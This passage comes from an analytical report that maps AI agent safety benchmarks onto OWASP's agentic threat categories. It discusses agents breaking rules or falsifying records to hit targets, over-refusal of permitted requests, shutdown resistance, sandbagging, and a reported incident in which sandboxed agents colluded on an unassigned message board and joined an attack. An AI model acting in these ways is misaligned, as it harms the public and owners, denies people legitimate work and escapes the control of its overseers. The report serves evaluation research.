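However, most of the 36 excluded records are failures of perception or planning, as are many household accidents. For example, a robot might microwave metal because it doesn't know that metal can spark. OWASP's defences against tool misuse include checking access, limiting how often an agent can call a tool and logging its calls. None of these would stop the robot, which has permission to use the microwave and switches it on only once.

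ASI02 therefore fairly describes how such an accident happens, but it doesn't cover the danger to people. Someone mapping benchmarks to OWASP's categories could give SafeAgentBench a partial mark and record injury or fire as the outcome. A full mark would suggest to a company with an email agent that the benchmark had tested something relevant to it.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target. Suppose a delivery company tells its agent to deliver 98 per cent of parcels on time, and the agent falsifies rest records so that drivers can keep driving. No outsider has interfered, and the agent has permission to edit the records.

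T7 covers this almost exactly. OWASP's scenarios include a trading agent that puts profit targets ahead of regulations. In the Top 10, ASI10 fits best. The security company Aikido gives an example with the same structure, in which an agent meant to cut costs does so by deleting backups.

The main objection to classifying these violations under ASI10 (Rogue Agents) is that an agent chasing its target may not have departed from its purpose, since the company asked for punctual deliveries and got them. If managers set an impossible target and ignored how the agent met it, the fault lies mainly with the company, and the name "Rogue Agents" would shift the blame to the software. ODCV-Bench partly addresses this by testing each scenario in two versions. In one, the instructions demand the result, and in the other, the agent is only under pressure from a performance measure. A violation in the second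 version is better evidence for ASI10 because the instructions did not demand the result.

The choice of code also depends on whether the agent knows it is breaking a rule. Li and colleagues use the term "deliberative misalignment" for agents that recognise a violation and proceed anyway. The agents in ROGUE-AI that deleted photos had missed a hazard, which fits ASI02. An agent that falsifies rest records despite recognising that this is illegal is a stronger candidate for ASI10. A scorer that checks only whether the records changed can't distinguish a knowing violation from an unwitting one, so a mapper would need a separate judgement of what the agent knew to divide ODCV-Bench results between the two codes.

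### Refusing legitimate requests

An agent can also do harm by failing to act, for example by refusing to give a doctor a patient's allergy record because medical data looks sensitive. AgentHarm includes harmless counterparts to its harmful tasks, which help detect such refusals. In SudoBench, GPT-5.4 turned away many people who had permission.

Security specialists usually define their field as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an agent that refuses to work is unavailable. T4 (Resource Overload) covers attacks that make an agent fail by exhausting its resources. If an attacker plants a false warning that makes the agent refuse, ASI01 applies, because the attacker has redirected the agent's decisions.

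Neither argument covers ordinary over-caution. The doctor's agent has plenty of computing power, nobody has tampered with its input, and no unauthorised action takes place. None of the ten ASI codes or 17 T codes describes an agent that wrongly declines a permitted request. This is the clearest gap of the four, and OWASP's advice could make over-caution worse, since its recommended defences include refusals and human confirmation.

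ROGUE-AI gives an idea of how much a defence can reduce task completion. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, none of the five models did any harm. But GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of these 27 runs (26 per cent), compared with 94 of 234 runs without a defence (40 per cent). The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different incidents. A company that looked only at security results would see that the defence prevented all harm in these runs, but not how many tasks were left unfinished.

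Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem either, since 24 of the 40 in Li and colleagues' survey measure safety without usefulness. Reporting a completion rate for legitimate requests next to each ASI score would be more practical than adding an eleventh category, because each defence can cause its own kind of refusal.

### Leaked and lost data

Data leakage is a common benchmark category, but OWASP gives it a separate entry only on its list for language model applications. Sotiropoulos's slides show the 2025 entry as Sensitive Information Disclosure. The agentic Top 10, as noted earlier, classifies a leak under the entry for its cause.

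Someone mapping benchmarks with only the agentic list may therefore have no category for an agent that reveals private data without an attacker, as in MAGPIE. The case could fit ASI02 if the agent sent the data through a legitimate tool, but not if it carelessly disclosed the data in a reply, which involves no tool. The language model list has an entry for this case, and using it avoids assigning the wrong code, as long as the matrix states which list each mark refers to.

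Neither list has a separate entry for data loss, although it was the most common harm in ROGUE-AI's 72 real-use incidents, with 32 cases compared with 10 for disclosure. But disclosure was the most common result of the injection attacks researchers demonstrated. A matrix organised by cause can hide this difference, because a test in which an agent leaks a database and one in which it deletes the database may both appear under ASI02. Harm labels that separate leakage from destructive action, like those in AGENTS4D, would show when a benchmark had tested only one of them.

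### Tests of agents' own tendencies

AgentMisalignment tests whether agents avoid oversight, resist shutdown, seek power or deliberately underperform without being told to. Other researchers test only shutdown resistance by giving an agent a task, telling it that it will be switched off before it finishes, and checking whether it interferes with the shutdown.

These tests come closest to the ordinary meaning of "Rogue Agents." PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security company's summary of the category, lists goal drift, scheming, collusion and self-replication among its patterns. The T7 scenario in which an agent avoids being shut down is practically a shutdown test.

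The summary also makes the category broader than OWASP's boundary rule does. According to PointGuard AI, an outside attack can start the drift, but the agent is rogue because of how it behaves afterwards. An agent compromised by an attacker and one that resisted shutdown on its own would then both count as ASI10. These cases need different tests, so a mark under ASI10 should indicate whether there was an attacker.

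It is harder to tell whether a test result shows a tendency at all. An agent that disables a shutdown script may be trying to survive, or it may have treated the script as one more obstacle to the user's task. If the agent is told to "finish all ten problems" and also told about a shutdown, it has to guess which has priority. A better test would include an instruction that shutdown comes first, and a second version with an equally disruptive obstacle that isn't a shutdown. If the agent removed the obstacle as often as the shutdown script, over-eagerness would be a better explanation than resistance to shutdown, and ASI02 might fit better than ASI10.

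#### A message board nobody assigned

An incident at OpenAI shows why such controls matter. In July 2026 the company tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. According to METR, an AI evaluation organisation that read the agents' messages, some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and noticed agents in other sandboxes. One opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without any attacker directing them.

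The incident fits ASI10 well, because the agents colluded and left the scope of their task. Wang and colleagues rebuilt its first step with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them couldn't finish because the key they needed had gone to another agent. A configuration file mentioned a message board that nobody had told them to use, and 11 of the 35 blocked agents posted requests there for their key. When the same line of the file mentioned a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

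In a separate set of runs with an explicit rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. These runs also included a sentence about scoring, so the rate isn't comparable with the 11 of 35.

One line of configuration determined whether the agents started to coordinate. They showed no tendency to collude in the version with the mirror, but researchers who ran only the version without it might have described collusion as a fixed trait of the model. A benchmark that measures tendencies therefore covers ASI10 only for the temptations and opportunities it includes. The reconstruction also went much less far than the real incident, since no key was handed over and no agent tried to leave its sandbox.

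### Whose interests each list protects

Many of these disagreements come from different assumptions about who needs protection, so a harm that is serious for one group can be missing from a list written for another. OWASP presents the Top 10 as guidance "to help organizations secure AI agents", so it mainly serves the companies that build and run them. AgentHarm covers harm to strangers whom a criminal might target, and SafeAgentBench covers harm to people and property near a robot.

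Zhang and Jiang argue that benchmarks have neglected the owner, meaning the organisation that deploys an agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. They define owner-harm with a simple comparison. If U is how well off the owner is, an agent's action causes owner-harm when

U(after) < U(before)

and the action contributed to the change. They list eight kinds, from leaked credentials and destroyed assets to an agent that acts without the required approval. The definition includes both accidents and attacks. It also explains why a filter that looks only at an action's content can fail, because forwarding a document to an outside address may be routine for one company and a disaster for another.

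Zhang and Jiang's coverage table supports the idea that security lists serve owners better than benchmarks do. AgentHarm partly covers four of the eight categories and misses the rest. AgentDojo fully covers one and partly covers four. OWASP's list for language model applications fully covers four, partly covers three and misses only leaks of sensitive business relationships, such as client lists. Zhang and Jiang wrote the eight categories themselves and didn't include OWASP's agentic list in the table.

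The headline experiment is less convincing. Zhang and Jiang's safety filter caught all 176 harmful scenarios from AgentHarm with no false alarms, but only 4 of AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals. They present this as a gap in defences against owner-harm, but an ordinary language model without special rules caught 62.7 per cent of the AgentHarm scenarios and 59.3 per cent (16 of 27) of the AgentDojo goals. They accept that the filter's gap came from rules that didn't transfer to new tools. The result is a reason not to judge a filter on one benchmark, but it doesn't show that harm to owners is harder to detect.

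More fundamentally, the definition of owner-harm excludes risks to other people when the owner loses nothing. If the delivery company's agent falsifies rest records and nobody ever finds out, the company makes more money while the tired drivers and other people on the road bear the risk. T7 would still apply, because OWASP's scenarios include illegal trades regardless of whether they are profitable. OWASP's older list therefore covers more than harms to owners, even though owners are its main readers.

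Owners and users can also disagree about who was harmed. Zhang and Jiang cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline hadn't authorised, and they count it as harm to the airline. For the customer, the harm was the airline's refusal to pay until a tribunal made it. A chatbot that gave customers no useful information about refunds would score well on a benchmark that measured only the airline's losses.

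The table compares some of the tests on this basis. The entries are an interpretation.

| Test | Who wants the action | Who is harmed | Closest OWASP code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | An outside attacker | The user | ASI01, ASI02 |
| ROGUE-AI, no attacker | The user, who doesn't know the danger | Usually the user or owner | Mostly ASI02 or ASI10 |
| AgentHarm | The user | Other people | None, or ASI10 on AIR's rule |
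| SafeAgentBench | The user | People and property nearby | ASI02 in part |
| ODCV-Bench | Nobody, but it helps meet a target | The public, and the owner if caught | T7; ASI10 in part |
| Refused legitimate requests | The user | The user | None |

A coverage matrix can list the types of harm each benchmark tests next to the OWASP codes. A hospital could then see that a benchmark with good coverage of ASI02 tests only for financial losses, not harm to patients.

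The same question of scope limits what a comparison between security frameworks can prove. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compared 16 frameworks on 193 threats and gave OWASP's agentic guidance the top score, 65.3 per cent. OWASP also led on threats to address during system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's chief AI office led on development and operation. The abstract states that no framework achieved majority coverage of any single category, which can't be true if coverage means the same thing there as it does in the 65.3 per cent score. The abstract's claim probably uses a stricter threshold, since OWASP's guidance seldom earned the top mark on an item.

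Non-determinism, the possibility that an agent behaves differently when given the same input, was the least covered area across the 16 frameworks. It averaged 1.231 on a three-point scale, followed by data leakage at 1.340. These scores only partly support the view that security frameworks are weaker on accidents. Non-determinism needs no attacker, but data leakage is a classic security concern and scored almost as low.

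The researchers prompted a language model to look for security threats to multi-agent systems, and one certified specialist reviewed the resulting inventory. Its nine categories include injection, memory poisoning and identity, but none is devoted to harmful requests from users, physical danger or refusals of legitimate work. A framework could score 100 per cent on all 193 items and still have no category that fits AgentHarm or SafeAgentBench.
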